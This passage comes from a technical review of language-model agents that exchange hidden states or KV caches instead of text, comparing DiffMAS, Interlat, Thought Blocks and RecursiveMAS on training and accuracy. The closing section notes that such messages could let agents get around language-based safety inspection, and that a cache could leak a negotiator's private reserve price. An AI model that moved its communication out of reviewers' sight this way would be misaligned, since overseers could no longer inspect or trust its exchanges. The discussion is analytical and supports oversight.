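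Both descriptions can be true. The program doesn't update any weights while the first three agents run, because the loss can't be computed until the solver answers. All four agents share one adapter, so the final agent's adapter is also the others'. On this reading, the program updates that adapter at the end, using a gradient that includes all four agents' use of it.

The caption could also mean that the program runs the first three agents with derivatives switched off, which is equivalent to a stop-gradient on the cache. Only the term for δ₄ would remain, and the earlier agents' messages would change only as a side effect of sharing the adapter. This would contradict the main text, the appendix, and Yu and colleagues' explanation of their results, which relies on earlier agents adapting to make the solver less uncertain. The first reading is therefore more likely. The code would show which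 reading is correct, but Yu and colleagues don't appear to have released it.

### How much the training helps

The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond and OpenBookQA test science knowledge, and the last two are programming tests. "Fine-tuned text" uses the same training data as DiffMAS, but its agents exchange written messages.

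| Test | One agent | Text | Fine-tuned text | LatentMAS | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.6 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.5 | 80.7 | not reported | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| MBPP+ | 64.8 | 69.5 | not reported | 74.6 | 74.8 |

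DiffMAS beats LatentMAS by 20 points on AIME 2024 and by 14.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but by less than one point on the programming tasks, and it ties on OpenBookQA. With a larger 32-billion-parameter model, it beats a single agent by only 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and does not beat it on AIME 2025.

The fine-tuned text model is the more informative comparison. It matches DiffMAS on AIME 2024, so learning to solve problems can explain the whole gain on that test, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They credit learned communication for DiffMAS's lead on the other tests. On AIME 2025, that lead is two problems out of 30. The leads on GPQA-Diamond and OpenBookQA are better evidence because those tests have more questions. But Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the text model as a single agent, without the planner, critic and refiner, so the two systems differ in more than the communication channel.

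Two other details suggest that the messages contribute less than the headline gain implies. When Yu and colleagues replaced the planner's and critic's segments with zeros during training, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 76.7% to 70.0%, still 20 points above a single agent. Training also consisted of at most four updates, since it used 210 mathematics problems once each, with at least 64 per update. The agents could hardly have developed much of a new code in so few updates.

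Yu and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent builds its segment without reading the others', and it scored 48.4% on GPQA-Diamond. This shows that agents benefit from building on one another's work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cross-agent gradient. Isolating that effect would require running DiffMAS with a stop-gradient on the cache.

### Interlat trains the receiver, then the sender

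*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Interlat, which trains the sender and receiver separately. The sender plans a household task, such as finding an object and heating it, in a text-based simulator. Interlat passes the last-layer hidden state for each token of the plan to the receiver, which chooses the actions. A communication adapter, a small attention network, first converts the states into a form the receiver can use.

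In the first stage, the sender is a fixed model, and the loss trains the receiver and the communication adapter. The loss has three parts:

- The receiver's error in predicting the correct response.
- A penalty for making similar predictions when the message comes from a different task.
- A penalty for straying from the predictions that the written plan would produce.

None of this reaches the sender, so the receiver learns to read messages that have not been adapted to it. Without the communication adapter, the success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 4.1%.

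On the same tasks, the receiver succeeded 64.3% of the time with written plans, 61.4% with hidden states from the wrong task and 62.1% with no message, so it uses the content of the right message. But a model that Du and colleagues trained without any messages reached 65.7%, so the benefit of communicating is closer to five points than to eight.

In the second stage, Du and colleagues freeze the receiver and the communication adapter and train a new sender to write much shorter messages, 8 to 128 hidden states long. The receiver's prediction error passes back through the frozen receiver and then the adapter to train the sender. Two further loss terms keep the receiver's response to the short message close to its response to the full one. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent also learned to send messages to frozen receivers, but it learned from its own return, whereas this sender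 learns from the receiver's loss.

Messages of eight states took 0.2 seconds to produce, compared with 9.2 seconds for full-length ones, and gave a success rate of 66.4% on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained short messages gave success rates between 60.5% and 62.9%, no clear improvement on the 62.2% that the receiver achieved with no message. Removing the receiver's prediction error from the sender's loss lowered success on familiar tasks by 2.4 points and made almost no difference on unfamiliar ones. The sender still learned about the receiver through the other two loss terms, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of the full cross-agent gradient.

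Du and colleagues also describe chains and trees of three agents that they could train jointly end to end. Each sender wrote 32 hidden states. The best arrangement succeeded on 62.9% of familiar tasks, compared with 61.2% for two agents using the same small model.

### Thought Blocks copies a slower sender

In *Thought Blocks*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a message writer without using the receiver's results. A LatentMAS agent builds its message in several sequential steps. To save time, the writer, a small attention network attached to a frozen model, replaces these steps with a single pass. It takes the sender's hidden states and produces a few input vectors, usually four, which the frozen model turns into keys and values for the next agent.

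During training, the same frozen model also takes the slow route, which yields target keys K* and values V*. The main loss is the squared distance between these targets and the writer's output, averaged over positions and layers:

L = average of ‖K − K*‖² + ‖V − V*‖²

A second term compares hidden states in the same way. Derivatives pass back through the frozen model into the writer, but the model is running as the sender at this point. The receiver is not involved, so its loss reaches no parameters. The writer is trained to imitate what an untrained sender would have sent, with no training signal for whether a different message would work better for the receiver.

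Across four models, Thought Blocks was on average 2.5 times as fast as LatentMAS and 0.72 points less accurate. Compared with exchanging text, it was 8.6 times as fast and 0.15 points less accurate.

RecursiveMAS, the source of the theorem about vanishing gradients, connects language-model agents in a loop and passes hidden states around it for several rounds. It freezes the language models and trains only the small networks between agents, by backpropagating a single loss on the final answer through every round.

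| System | What training changes | What the receiver's loss reaches |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Nothing | Nothing |
| DiffMAS | Shared LoRA adapter | The adapter as all four agents use it, on the likelier reading |
| Interlat, first stage | Receiver and communication adapter | Receiver and communication adapter |
| Interlat, second stage | Sender | Sender |
| Thought Blocks | Message writer | Nothing |
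| RecursiveMAS, main stage | Links between agents | Links between agents |

### Agents with no loss of their own

DiffMAS's planner has no loss of its own, so only the solver's answer trains its messages. The planner and critic get their roles only from their prompts, and training doesn't check whether the planner's segment contains a plan or whether the critic finds mistakes. If the solver did better with a cache full of half-finished calculations, training would push the planner toward producing those.

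The coin game's sender was in a similar position when it learned only from the receiver's loss, but that sender also had its own return, which the gradient ignored. The planner has no separate return that could conflict with the solver's loss, so that loss serves as a team objective.

A brief literature search found no system of this kind that trains language-model agents on individual rewards. Liu's framework also leaves out why an agent sends a message, and Liu suggests adding this in order to analyse incentives.

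Such a system would share IC3Net's problem with message content. Suppose one agent sells a car to another, each is rewarded with its own profit, and a program backpropagates the sum of their losses through a shared cache. The buyer's loss would train the seller's keys and values to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller's cache might reveal this price even without training, because Cheng and colleagues' receiver could read a private list from an untrained sender's cache.

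### When people need to read the messages

Liu finds that hidden states work best when the agents are closely connected, run compatible models and exchange intermediate results that no user needs to see. He doesn't conclude that they are better than text in general. Hidden states also have to save more time than it takes to transfer and convert them, which may not happen when a large cache is sent over a slow network.

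People can read natural-language messages immediately, which Liu considers essential for debugging, safety reviews and checking whether agents are behaving as intended. Liu also recommends text when agents belong to different organisations. Du and colleagues acknowledge that agents could use hidden-state messages to get around safety measures that inspect language.

Liu, as well as Guan and colleagues, suggests using text wherever people need a record and hidden states for frequent internal exchanges. In Liu's version, a short readable statement accompanies the cache. Reviewers who check only the statement could miss an altered cache, so Liu proposes cryptographically binding the statement to the cache. A signature can prove that nobody changed the cache in transit, but not that the statement describes the cache's contents.
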